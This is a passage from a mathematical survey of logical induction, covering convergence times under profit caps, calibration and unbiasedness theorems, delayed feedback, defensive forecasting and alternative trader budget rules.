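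For many sequences of sentences, there is no efficient way to tell which ones are true. Consider sentences of the form "this remote digit of pi is a 7", with positions that grow far too fast for anyone to calculate the digits in time. Suppose the price of each one sooner or later reaches 10 cents and stays there for a while before the answer is known. It would then be strange if the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ were 5 cents again and again. Preemptive learning rules this out. Take any sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. Let $p_n$ be the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$, and let $h_n$ be the highest price that this sentence will reach on day $n$ or later. Then

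$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} p_n=\liminf_{n\to\infty} h_n,$$

where the lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level that it keeps coming close to. If $h_n$ is at least 10 cents for every late sentence, then $p_n$ cannot keep falling noticeably below 10 cents. A matching equation covers prices that are too high.

In the proof, trader $k$ buys shares of the $k$th sentence on day $k$ if it is cheap, and gradually sells those shares once the price has risen. It ends up with no shares, so its profit doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. The magnitude counts both the shares bought and the shares sold, so a profit of 10 cents a share is a return of 5 percent. The resale may take arbitrarily long, so without the lemma a trader running all these strategies at once could fall ever deeper into debt.

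When the sequence repeats a single sentence, preemptive learning makes the lowest price that keeps recurring equal to the highest, so the price converges. This is a second proof of the convergence theorem. But preemptive learning only makes today's prices match the market's later prices. It doesn't show that 10 cents is the right price for a claim that a digit of pi has a particular value.

### From a profit cap to a number of rounds

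The cap on each copy's profit gives a rough estimate of how long an error can last under the logical induction algorithm. A copy in place 10 with a budget of 3 dollars can make at most 24,576 dollars. If an error gives it a sure profit of 10 cents a day, the error can last up to 245,760 days, or about 673 years.

A trader that reinvests its profits reaches the cap much sooner. Suppose it starts with 3 dollars and earns 10 percent in each round, where a round is the time from placing a bet until the bet settles. After $r$ rounds its profit is $3\times1.1^r-3$ dollars, which reaches 24,576 after about 95 rounds. For a return of $g$ per round, the number is

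$$r\approx\frac{\ln\!\big(1+3\cdot2^{k+b}/b\big)}{\ln(1+g)} .$$

With a budget of 3 dollars, the numerator is almost exactly $\ln(1/w)$, where $w=2^{-k-b}$ is the copy's weight in TradingFirm. The same quantity bounds the regret of a market of Kelly bettors. A trader in such a market that starts with a share $w$ of the money and increases its share by 10 percent a round would also own all of it after about 95 rounds.

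Small errors last longer because traders earn less from exploiting them. The table shows how many rounds the same copy needs to reach its cap if it keeps buying theorems at a given price.

| Price of each theorem | Return per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 100% | 13 |
| 90 cents | 11% | 86 |
| 99 cents | 1% | 897 |

These estimates assume that a polynomial-time trader can recognise the error, wins every bet and stakes nearly all it has. It can't stake everything, because Budgeter stops the 3-dollar copy from trading if the trader's worst-case net worth ever reaches −3 dollars. The estimates also assume that the mispricing continues however much the trader orders. MarketMaker sets prices so that TradingFirm can gain almost nothing, so an error can last only if other traders keep losing money on the opposite bets.

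The most important assumption is that each bet settles before the next one begins, because a round can last arbitrarily long. If a bet placed on day $n$ settles on day $4n$, then 95 rounds multiply the date by $4^{95}$, or roughly $10^{57}$. The delays can easily be longer. If the process proves the $n$th theorem on day $10^n$, a trader that stakes everything on the tenth theorem on day 10 gets its money back on day ten billion. If it then stakes everything on the ten-billionth theorem, the second bet settles on day $10^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

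The estimates also count only the errors that the trader can bet on one after another. While the trader's money is tied up, the reasoner can misprice any number of other theorems without bringing the trader closer to its cap.

### Delay without undecidability

Delayed feedback causes problems even without a market, budgets or undecidable sentences. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies forecasters that must make more and more predictions before they learn the outcomes. In its main example, someone flips a fair coin and asks for one prediction of the result, flips a second coin and asks for ten predictions, flips a third and asks for a hundred, and so on. The forecasters learn how each coin landed only after they have made all their predictions about it.

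The best forecast is always 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 each time. After five coins, its total loss over 11,111 predictions is about 2,778. A gambler that is always certain of heads has a squared error of 0 or 1. The fifth coin accounts for 10,000 of the predictions, so if it lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most 1,111, however badly it did before. About half the time, the gambler has a much lower loss than the best possible forecaster. If one gambler always predicts heads and another always predicts tails, no forecaster's average regret can go to zero. The regret bound for Kelly bettors avoids this problem only because each bet settles before the next one opens.

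Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor solve the problem by comparing two forecasters only on predictions made after the outcome of the previous compared prediction was known, so each coin counts at most once. If one of the listed forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some sequence of questions, and all the answers eventually arrive, their algorithm's predictions on that sequence become equally good.

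A budget has a similar effect in a market. A gambler with a budget of 1 dollar can't make 10,000 bets of 50 cents on one coin flip before the result is revealed, so a single lucky flip can't make it rich. The same limit restricts how much a trader that knows the answer can bet.

Comparing forecasters this way takes a very long time. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor calculate how long their algorithm needs for a finite list of forecasters that keep disagreeing, and comment that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". They start from the first day and find the latest date by which the forecasters must disagree and the feedback must arrive. They then repeat the calculation from that date, with the number of repetitions growing with the logarithm of the confidence required. If delays grow rapidly, each repetition can make the date many times later, as in the example of the trader with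 two bets.

### Why no program can calculate a deadline

Mathematical sentences pose a further obstacle that no choice of budgets can remove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which a logical inductor will believe it. This holds whenever the underlying theory is consistent and rich enough to describe what computer programs do, as Peano arithmetic is.

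Suppose there were such a program. Given a sentence $\phi$ and a margin $\varepsilon$, it outputs a day $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ such that, if $\phi$ is provable, its price is above $1-\varepsilon$ on every later day. One could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

- The first search looks for a proof of $\phi$.
- The second looks for a missed deadline, meaning a whole number $b$ and a day $n$ later than $f(\phi,1/b)$ on which the price is still $1-1/b$ or less.

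If $\phi$ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does, because the price meets every deadline. If $\phi$ is not provable, only the second search succeeds, because the price of an unprovable sentence cannot converge to 1 dollar. If it did, a trader could exploit the market by selling one share each time the gap between the price and 1 dollar halved, just as the earlier trader bought one share each time a price halved.

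One of the two searches therefore always succeeds and shows whether $\phi$ is provable. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of such a theory, so the deadline program cannot exist.

Budgets do not cause this. Suppose a reasoner prices every sentence at zero until the process proves it, and at 1 dollar from then on. It has no traders and ties up no capital, but nobody can calculate a deadline for its beliefs either, because no program can calculate how long a theorem's shortest proof might be. The same is true of any reasoner with computable prices that converge to 1 dollar for all theorems and for nothing else.

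Once a theorem has been proved, the logical induction algorithm does limit how long the theorem's price can stay too low. Suppose a trader waits until it has confirmed the proof and then orders 2 shares on the first day, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, whenever the price is 90 cents or less. It tapers its orders to zero between 90 and 95 cents to keep them continuous. These purchases cannot lose money in any plausible world, so Budgeter never reduces them. If the trader is in place 10 on the algorithm's list, its copy with a budget of 1 dollar can make at most 6,144 dollars. On the sixteenth day, at a price of 90 cents or less, it would order 65,536 shares and gain at least 6,553 dollars. That would exceed the limit, so the price must stay above 90 cents from that day on. Each place further down the list adds about one day, so a trader in place 1,000 would take about 1,006 days.

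Before the proof, the trader cannot keep doubling its orders like this, because it could still lose the money in some plausible worlds. It can bet only what its budget allows, then must wait for the proof. The profit cap still limits how many bets it can win in a row, but no longer determines when the last error occurs. Budgets therefore partly explain why patterns among unproved theorems are learned slowly, but the unpredictable wait for a proof is due to undecidability.

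### The search for faster versions

Better algorithms might shorten the delays that budgets cause. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to calculate each day's prices and how many days the prices take to settle, but they do not determine its size. Even the running time of their own algorithm depends on the order in which it lists traders and tries out prices. They suggest experimenting with a narrow subject, only very fast traders, and standard numerical methods for finding approximately stable prices, but they do not guarantee that this would work well.

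*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cites logical induction and trains language models against bettors from restricted classes, including an opponent that learns how to bet. Earlier researchers calculated Dutch books against language models only to measure how inconsistent the models' probabilities were.

The original criterion is still used as a theoretical model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, proposes it for a program that must estimate whether another program will cooperate with it while the search for a proof continues. The lack of a deadline for the price to settle matters a great deal here, because the program may have to choose its move before then.

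## How well calibrated is a market of budget-limited traders?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives an 80 percent probability happen about 80 percent of the time. This test also applies to prices that have not settled, because calibration concerns averages over many sentences and doesn't require any single price to be right. Logical inductors have only a weak form of calibration in general, but a much stronger form on sentences whose answers arrive before the next prediction is due.

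### Recurring calibration and recurring unbiasedness

Take a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, and suppose the deductive process eventually proves or refutes every one. Let $p_i$ be the price of the $i$th sentence on day $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. To check the reasoner's 80 percent predictions, one could look at the days when the price was between 79 and 81 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give each day a weight $w_i$, which is 0 outside this range and rises steadily to 1 a short distance inside it, so that continuous traders can use the weights too. The frequency of truth among these predictions is

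$$f_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

If the weights add up to infinity, so that the reasoner makes such predictions often enough, then $f_n$ has a limit point between 0.79 and 0.81. This result is called recurring calibration, and it holds for any other range too. A limit point is a number that a sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If $f_n$ converges, its limit is its only limit point, so in the long run between 79 and 81 percent of these sentences are true. If $f_n$ doesn't converge, it keeps coming back to the range but may spend most of its time far away.

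A reasoner can also easily fake good calibration. Suppose it assigned 80 percent to 100 sentences, and only 70 of them were true. If it then assigns 80 percent to 50 more sentences that it knows are true, its record becomes 120 out of 150, which is exactly 80 percent.

A second theorem, recurring unbiasedness, deals with this trick. The weights can now be any numbers from 0 to 1 that a polynomial-time program can calculate continuously from the prices so far, as long as they add up to infinity. They might pick out every second sentence, or the days when some other price is high. For any such weights, the average error

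$$e_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,(p_i-t_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

has 0 as a limit point. If a program could recognise the sentences that the reasoner used as padding, and the reasoner kept adding more, then weights that select only those sentences would give an average error of −20 cents forever. A logical inductor therefore can't keep up the trick. Recurring calibration is the special case in which the weights select a range of prices.

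### Correct probabilities can look badly calibrated

Garrabrant and colleagues use an example with clusters of sentences to show why the average error may not stay near zero. The first cluster contains one sentence, and each later cluster contains ten times as many as the one before. All the sentences in a cluster are equivalent to a single claim, that a certain digit of pi is even. The positions of these digits grow so fast that nobody can compute them in time, so a sensible reasoner prices every sentence at 50 cents.

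The table shows what happens to this reasoner's record if the clusters are alternately true and false.

| Cluster | Sentences | Truth value | Frequency of truth at the end | Day when the frequency is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% | none |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9% | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | true | 91% | 20 |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 9% | 202 |

During the fourth cluster, the frequency of truth is between 40 and 60 percent only from day 169 to day 252, which is 84 days out of 1,000. If a cluster has the same truth value as the one before, the frequency doesn't come near 50 percent. By the time it ends, each cluster makes up at least nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the frequency is then either above 90 percent or below 10 percent.

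Checking conditional probabilities would account for the fact that anyone who knows the first answer in a cluster knows the rest, but it is hard to recover plain probabilities from them. The answers to the first $n-1$ sentences can come out in $2^{n-1}$ ways, and the plain probability of the $n$th sentence combines a conditional probability for each. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that small errors in these conditional probabilities would make the result useless.

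Fifty cents is nevertheless the best price, and a logical inductor learns it if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem. The theorem that shows this allows for delay by defining "unpredictable" in terms of patient weights, which put no more than a fixed total on the days between $n$ and some much later day $f(n)$. Under patient weights, a cluster of a million sentences can't count as a million separate successes. If the frequency of truth converges to one half under all patient weights, the prices converge to 50 cents.

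The trader in the proof is patient because it limits its open bets. Suppose the price kept falling below 45 cents. The trader buys at those prices but never holds more than one share whose result is still unknown, so a single digit of pi can cost it at most about 45 cents. About half of its shares pay 1 dollar, so it gains at least 5 cents a share on average, and over many clusters its profits grow without limit. A trader that bought one share every day would have the same average profit per share, but in the seventh cluster it would hold a million shares that all depend on one digit.

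### How a trader bets against a bias

Garrabrant and colleagues prove recurring unbiasedness by showing that a trader could exploit an average error that stayed on one side of zero. For example, the average error might stay below −20 cents from some day on, meaning that shares have been underpriced by more than 20 cents on average.

Even then, buying one share a day isn't safe. The average error covers every day since the first, so a long run of good results can offset a long run of later bad ones. If the price is always 50 cents and the first 1,000 sentences are true, the next 428 can all be false before the average error rises above −20 cents. A trader that started on day 1,001 and bought a share a day would lose 214 dollars over those 428 days, and Budgeter would have stopped its copies with budgets below 214 dollars from trading.

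The proof therefore uses a series of traders that each buy only one share in total, spread over many days. In this example, the trader that starts on day $k$ buys $0.1/(k+1)$ of a share each day. Trader 99 buys a thousandth of a share a day for 1,000 days, up to day 1,098. By that day, one share of every sentence so far would together be worth at least 219.60 dollars more than they cost. No share can gain more than 1 dollar, so the first 98 sentences account for at most 98 dollars of this gain. The sentences that trader 99 bought account for at least the other 121.60 dollars, and its thousandth of a share in each earns it at least a thousandth of that, about 12 cents. Later traders buy smaller pieces over more days because the sentences before they start can account for more of the gain. By the same calculation, each of them makes at least 10 cents on its one share.

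The traders may also have to wait a very long time for their results, but the return-on-investment lemma from the previous section holds for any delay. Under the lemma, the sizes of such a series of investments must shrink to zero. Each of these traders buys a full share, so the average error can't stay below −20 cents. The same argument with traders that sell shows that it can't stay above +20 cents either, and the argument works for any other margin.

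The average must therefore keep returning to zero or crossing it. As the total weight grows, each new sentence changes the average by less, so eventually every crossing brings the average close to zero, which makes zero a limit point.

The argument fails if the error doesn't last. In the cluster example, the average error swings between about −40 and +40 cents. A trader that spreads one purchase over many days may finish buying just after a large cluster has gone against the trader.

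### When results arrive in time

The unbiasedness from feedback theorem rules out such swings on sentences with timely answers. It applies to averages that give weight only to the sentences priced on an increasing sequence of days $f(1), f(2), f(3)$ and so on. If a program can work out whether each of these sentences is true by the time the next day in the sequence arrives, the average error over them converges to zero.

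Suppose the digits in the cluster example were easier to compute, so that each answer was available before the next cluster began. One could then choose the first sentence of every cluster, and the average error on those sentences would converge to zero, even though the record over all sentences would still swing back and forth. The theorem gives no guarantee for the original digits, because no program can compute them in time.

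In the proof, a trader starts with an imaginary dollar and always stakes in proportion to its current wealth. On each chosen day it buys $\varepsilon w$ shares for every dollar it has, where $w$ is the day's weight and $\varepsilon$ a small constant. It sells them on the next chosen day. By then a short computation gives the answer, so the price is already close to 1 dollar or to zero, by a version of provability induction. The trader therefore doesn't have to wait for the deductive process to output a proof, and all its capital is free again before the next bet. If it buys at price $p$ and sells at price $r$, its wealth changes by

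$$W_{\text{new}}=W\,\big(1+\varepsilon\, w\,(r-p)\big).$$

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to Kelly betting, and here too the trader never loses all its money.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, every weight is 1, and the price is always 50 cents. Each true sentence multiplies the trader's wealth by 1.05, and each false one multiplies it by 0.95. If the trader starts with one dollar and only 10 of the first 100 sentences are true, its wealth shrinks to 1.6 cents. But if 180 of the next 200 are true, its wealth grows to about 38 dollars.

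The trader's wealth depends on the total error so far, however the errors were spread over time. In symbols, if $S_n$ is the total weight of the first $n$ chosen sentences,

$$\ln W_n \ \ge\ \varepsilon\,S_n\,(-e_n-2\varepsilon)-C$$

for some constant $C$. Whenever the average error falls below $-3\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least $\varepsilon^2S_n-C$. If this happens infinitely often, its wealth has no upper limit, even if the average error is zero or positive most of the time. The trader would exploit the market without ever risking more than 1 dollar, so in a logical inductor the average error can fall that low only finitely many times. That is why timely answers give convergence, where recurring unbiasedness gives only a limit point.

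The profit cap in the logical induction algorithm gives a rough idea of the speed. For a trader in place 10 with a budget of 1 dollar, the cap is 6,144 dollars. At a price of 50 cents, with 90 percent of the sentences true, the trader would reach the cap after about 225 sentences, which takes less than eight months with one answer a day. If each chosen day comes ten times as late as the one before, 225 sentences take roughly $10^{225}$ days.

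### Delay also defeats learners without budgets

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor find the same difficulty for forecasters that have no money, so the swings may not come from limiting what traders can stake. Their coin-flip example, described in the previous section, has the same structure as the clusters.

Suppose the latest coin lands heads, and a forecaster gave heads an average probability of 0.5 or less. The forecaster's total loss then exceeds that of a gambler who always predicts heads by at least 15 percent of the largest possible loss. If the coin lands tails, a gambler who always predicts tails has the same advantage over any forecaster that gave heads an average probability of 0.5 or more. To keep its average regret low against both gamblers, a forecaster would have to give an average probability above 0.5 to whichever side each fair coin lands on.

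Giving later predictions less weight can fix this, but only if the weights suit the delays, which one would have to know in advance. When the groups grow tenfold, weighting the $n$th prediction in proportion to $1/n$ gives each coin roughly equal influence, so no single coin can make a gambler look good. With the same weights, the latest coin dominates again if the forecaster has to predict the $k$th coin $10^{10^k}$ times, though a different weighting would handle that case.

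Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm, called EvOp, instead compares forecasters in pairs, following the rule from the previous section that each test question must come after the answer to the last. For forecasters $i$ and $j$ and a whole number $m$, it uses only questions on which their predictions differ by more than $1/m$. EvOp then gives forecaster $i$ the score

$$\max_{j,\,m}\Big(i-j-m+\sum_{\text{test questions}}\big(\ell_i-\ell_j-\tfrac{c}{m^2}\big)\Big),$$

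where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the two squared errors on a question and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Low scores are good, and each day EvOp copies the forecaster with the lowest score. The term $i$ is a handicap for forecasters far down the list. The terms $-j$ and $-m$ make it harder for obscure rivals, or rivals that differ only slightly, to spoil a good forecaster's score by luck.

If forecaster $j$ makes the best possible predictions and forecaster $i$ differs from it by more than $1/m$, then $i$'s expected loss exceeds $j$'s by more than $1/m^2$ per question. This exceeds the allowance of $c/m^2$, so $i$'s score grows without limit if they keep disagreeing, while $j$'s score stays bounded. EvOp therefore ends up copying only forecasters whose predictions converge to the best ones.

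On average, the heads gambler in the coin example loses a quarter of a point more per coin than a forecaster that always predicts 0.5. After 40 coins it is about 10 points behind, but by then the forecasters have made more than $10^{39}$ predictions.

EvOp's guarantee applies only if some forecaster on the list is exactly optimal on the questions concerned. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor leave open how to match the best available forecaster when none is optimal. They also have no reason to expect that the probabilities EvOp gives to a sentence and its negation add up to 1, as a logical inductor's do in the long run. They prove the guarantee for outcomes that are really random, and lacked a satisfactory definition of what looks random to a forecaster with limited time, which they would need to apply it to computations. The patient weights in *Logical Induction* are based on their idea of counting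 only predictions made after earlier answers are known.

### Defensive forecasting

Defensive forecasting uses the same kind of betting argument and obtains explicit rates, but it assumes that answers arrive promptly. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced the method as a game in *Defensive forecasting* (2005). In each round, a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function that gives the number of shares it would buy or sell at each possible price. Another player, Forecaster, then chooses the price, and the outcome is revealed.

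Forecaster picks a price at which Skeptic doesn't trade, if there is one. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster chooses $1, and if Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster chooses $0. Skeptic's capital therefore never grows. MarketMaker does the same for many sentences at once, but the proof for a single sentence needs only the fact that a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, extends the result to questions with more than two answers.

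To get calibrated forecasts, one chooses a Skeptic that would grow rich if the forecasts were badly calibrated. How much this achieves depends on the Skeptic. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, start with a Skeptic whose bets depend only on the total error so far. The method then forecasts a zero chance of rain on the first day and repeats the previous day's outcome as its forecast on each later day. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is within a tenth of a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather. But if wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, every forecast is completely wrong.

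A better Skeptic also takes the level of the forecast into account. Perdomo and Recht give a version in which the total weighted error after $T$ forecasts is at most $\sqrt{2T}$, for all weights between 0 and 1 that vary no faster than the forecast does. After 10,000 forecasts, the bound is 141, or 1.4 percentage points per forecast. For a narrow window like 79 to 81 percent, the weights have to change much faster, and the bound is about twelve times as large. Perdomo and Recht also warn that calibrated forecasts can be useless. If half the outcomes are 1 in no discernible order, someone who always forecasts 50 percent is calibrated but gives no information about which outcomes will be 1.

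If we instead group forecasts by their exact values, continuous weights are no longer enough and the forecaster has to randomise. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomising forecaster can keep total calibration error over $T$ forecasts to order $T^{2/3}$, whatever the outcomes. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) improves on this slightly and cites a lower limit of order $T^{0.528}$ that Qiao and Valiant proved. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{0.528}$ is about 1,500. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) reaches order $\sqrt T$, which would be 1,000 on the same basis, by using a weaker condition than calibration.

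*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) also limits Skeptic's stakes. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and may not make a bet that could take it below zero, and Forecaster wins if that capital stays bounded. This is close to the definition of exploitation, except that each outcome arrives before the next bet, so Skeptic's capital is a single known number and doesn't vary between plausible worlds. The floor also matters less in defensive forecasting, because Forecaster prevents every gain as it arises. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer drop the floor in their main theorem.

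Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, show how to extend such guarantees to delayed answers. Multicalibration means that the average error is close to zero under every weighting in a chosen class, much as in recurring unbiasedness. In their method, a learning algorithm picks the weighting predicted to expose the largest error, and the forecaster then chooses a forecast, possibly at random, for which that weighting exposes almost no error. If the learner does nearly as well as the best weighting in hindsight, no weighting can have exposed much error. Only the learner uses the answers, so it can be replaced with one that tolerates delay without changing the rest of the method.

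Their example is a doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease and finds out only at a follow-up visit, while new patients keep arriving. If $D$ is the sum of all the delays, the total error for a standard class of weightings is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T+D}.$$

With a million patients and a 100-day delay for each, this is about 10,000, or one percentage point per patient, again ignoring constant factors. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, find that delay affects regret similarly in a wide range of learning problems. They split regret into the part a learner would have without delay and a part that grows with the square root of the total delay.

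The average error in Farina and Perdomo's bound goes to zero as long as the total delay $D$ grows more slowly than $T^2$. The cluster example narrowly fails this condition. If the answers for each cluster arrive when it ends, the total delay at that point is about $0.4\,T^2$. No better method could help, because whatever prices the reasoner lists, an unpredictable cluster adds an error of at least half its size at least half the time. Bets made on day $n$ and settled on day $4n$, as in the previous section, also fail the condition, with a total delay of about $1.5\,T^2$.

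| Guarantee | When answers must arrive | Limit on the bettor's losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring unbiasedness | eventually | any finite amount | average error keeps returning to zero |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | before the next counted sentence | any finite amount | average error converges to zero |
| Defensive forecasting | after every forecast | none needed | average error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ |
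| Multicalibration with delays | total delay grows more slowly than $T^2$ | no bettor's wealth involved | average error shrinks like $\sqrt{T+D}/T$ |
| EvOp | eventually | no bettor's wealth involved | predictions converge to those of an optimal forecaster on the list |

The methods with explicit rates protect against a class of tests chosen beforehand. The two theorems about logical inductors cover every polynomial-time test at once, including tests nobody has thought of, but they give no rate, because a bias may be visible only to a trader very far down the list.

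Betting can also check a forecaster from outside. In *Bet on Features* (2026), an auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a forecaster's claim that outcomes will fall within a stated range a certain fraction of the time. Each bet is limited so that the auditor's wealth can't become negative. If the claim is correct, the chance that the auditor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a large gain is evidence against the claim. Without the limit, an auditor using the doubling strategy would almost always make a profit, even if the claim were correct.

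All of these checks require knowing whether a sentence is true, but some mathematical sentences can never be proved or disproved. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) studies what one can still test by comparing two forecasters. It calls them mutually calibrated if their probabilities could both come from the same prior beliefs and different evidence. If they couldn't, a third party can make a sure profit by trading with both, without knowing any outcome. Only tests of this kind apply to a logical inductor's prices for undecidable sentences. Traders can profit from prices that are inconsistent with each other, but nobody can ever use a record of outcomes to check whether 30 cents was the right price for such a sentence.

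## What changes if the spending rule is changed?

Budgeter limits what each trader can lose in any plausible world. A market could limit its traders differently, or leave some of them without a limit. This choice affects what the market learns and whether it has a stable price.

### Unlimited money for some traders

Hobson (2023), in *What happens with logical induction when*, asks whether a market could do without the deductive process if some of its traders had unlimited money. Hobson suggests translating each axiom into a trader. One such trader would push the price of every sentence X towards 1 dollar minus the price of "not X", and could lose up to $n$ dollars on day $n$. Other traders have limited budgets, so they could not forever keep the two prices from adding up to 1 dollar.

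In his reply, Mark Xu tentatively agrees but points out a problem with continuity. If a trader with infinite money buys X at every price below 1 dollar, its order jumps from infinite to zero when the price reaches 1 dollar. Xu would replace it with a family of traders whose orders change more and more steeply with price and whose funds grow without limit. Without the deductive process, Budgeter also lacks the proofs it uses to calculate how much ordinary traders can still lose.

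MarketMaker needs finite orders because it has to add them up. Suppose one well-funded trader treats X as an axiom and orders $N(1-p)$ shares at a price of $p$ dollars, while another treats "not X" as an axiom and sells $Mp$ shares. Their orders balance when

$$N(1-p)=Mp,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{N}{N+M}.$$

If $N$ and $M$ are equal, the price is 50 cents, whether they are a hundred or a million. If $N$ is nine times $M$, the price is 90 cents. Finite funds always give a price, even when the axioms contradict each other. But the price depends on the ratio of the funds, and two infinite amounts have no definite ratio. Xu therefore expects the market to fail because no price stops the trading. If we instead let infinite purchases and infinite sales cancel, every price between 0 and 1 dollar is equally acceptable.

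Hobson also asks whether the other traders could make unlimited money from inconsistent axioms. They could if the balance of funds kept changing. Suppose $N$ is nine times $M$ on odd days and a ninth of $M$ on even days, with both growing over time. The price then alternates between about 90 and 10 cents and never converges. An ordinary trader can buy one share each even day and sell it the next, gaining about 80 cents each time from the well-funded traders and never risking much more than 10 cents.

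Hobson is partly interested in reasoning about impossible suppositions, for instance by funding a trader that is certain Fermat's Last Theorem is false. *Counterfactual Induction*, a forum post by Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, approaches this problem through proof lengths. If the shortest contradiction from some axioms takes a million symbols, but adding a sentence shortens it to a thousand, that sentence is worth at most about a thousandth of a dollar. The resulting values need not be probabilities. Under Appel's conditions, four mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, can each be worth 50 cents. If prices were ordinary probabilities, one share of each would cost 1 dollar in total but be worth 2 dollars, so a trader could gain a dollar by buying all four. Appel's market therefore has to use prices that break the usual laws of probability.

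### Limiting shares instead of losses

Under the standard rule, a trader can buy any number of shares of a sentence once the process has proved it. Appel wanted to prevent this in a decision problem called Troll Bridge, and so proposed a different rule in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018). If a trader proposes the trade $T_n$ on day $n$, its copy with budget $b$ makes the trade

$$\frac{T_n}{\max(1,\;m_n/a_n)},$$

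where $m_n$ is the number of shares in the proposed trade and $a_n$ is the copy's budget plus its worst-case net worth so far. The copy can therefore trade at most $a_n$ shares that day, whatever they cost and whatever the process has proved.

A new copy with a budget of 3 dollars can buy at most 3 shares, whereas Budgeter would have let it buy 300 at a price of 1 cent each. Appel's rule also limits purchases that carry no risk. A copy with a one-cent budget can buy only a hundredth of a share in total, even if it buys 1+1=2 and its denial in equal amounts at a combined price of 95 cents.

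The new rule is more lenient in one respect. The earlier trader buys one share of A at 50 cents on each of three days and orders two more on the fourth. Budgeter lets its copy with a $2 budget buy one share on day 4, then permanently stops it from trading. Under Appel's rule, the copy buys only half a share and still has 25 cents available. If the process proves A on day 5, the copy's 3.5 shares have cost $1.75 and are worth $3.50, so it can trade up to 3.75 shares that day.

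The resulting prices do not form a logical inductor. Suppose the process has proved A, but on day $n$ the price of A is still $g_n$ dollars below 1 dollar. A copy that buys as many shares as the rule allows multiplies its available wealth by $1+g_n$. The cap on each copy's profit still applies, so this wealth cannot grow without limit, and the gaps $g_n$ must add up to a finite amount. The gaps therefore shrink to zero, but they could be as large as $1/n^2$. A trader that bought $n^3$ shares of A on day $n$ would then gain $n$ dollars with no possible loss. It would exploit the market, and the rule would prevent its copies from placing orders large enough to close the gap.

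The market also responds to proofs more slowly. Under the standard rule, the earlier trader in place 10 doubles its order every day, which forces the price of a proven sentence permanently above 90 cents by the sixteenth day. Under Appel's rule, the copy of this trader with a budget of 1 dollar starts with one share and can increase its wealth by only 10 percent on a day when the price is 90 cents. It needs about 92 such days to reach its profit cap of 6,144 dollars. The cap limits the number of these days, but they can be far apart, so it doesn't determine when the last one occurs.

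Appel nevertheless argues that the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold. A polynomial-time trader still cannot exploit the new market if the trader's daily trades, counted in shares, stay below its worst-case net worth plus some constant. Nearly all the traders in the proofs meet this condition as a side effect of being designed to avoid unlimited debt. The trader that profits from price swings, for example, never holds more than one share. According to Appel, the return-on-investment lemma and the theorem on unbiasedness from feedback still hold, and most of the other results follow from them. For the rest, Appel would change the traders, for instance by limiting them to trading at most one share a day.

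This is an outline, not a full set of new proofs, but it fits the traders described in the previous two sections. If it is right, the logical induction criterion is stronger than its main consequences require.

### Why the final prices can be exploited

Each price in a logical inductor converges to a limit. Appel shows in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a reasoner would fail the logical induction criterion if it used these limits as its prices from the first day and never changed them.

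The proof uses sentences about the first digits of an infinite string of zeros and ones. These sentences form a binary tree. Level 1 contains "the string starts with 0" and "the string starts with 1", and level $m$ contains $2^m$ sentences, one for each possible sequence of the first $m$ digits. Exactly one sentence on each level is true. The final prices obey the laws of probability, so the prices on each level add up to 1 dollar, and at least one sentence on level $m$ costs $2^{-m}$ dollars or less.

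A trader works through the tree one sentence at a time. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends the money on the next sentence. Since the prices never change, it gets its dollar back every time, so its worst-case net worth never falls below −1 dollar. On level 10 it reaches a sentence that costs less than a tenth of a cent, so its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. It is then ahead by at least 1,023 dollars in worlds where that sentence is true. On deeper levels the gains grow without limit.

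The gains can all occur in a single world. Following the lower-priced branch at each step down from the top of the tree at least halves the price each time, and in the world where that path is true, the trader's gains on its best days keep growing. Appel's example for Peano arithmetic used statements about the consistency of ever stronger axioms. A commenter pointed out that some of those branches match no possible world, because the consistency of the stronger axioms implies that of the weaker ones. The commenter added that a tree of self-referential sentences avoids this problem.

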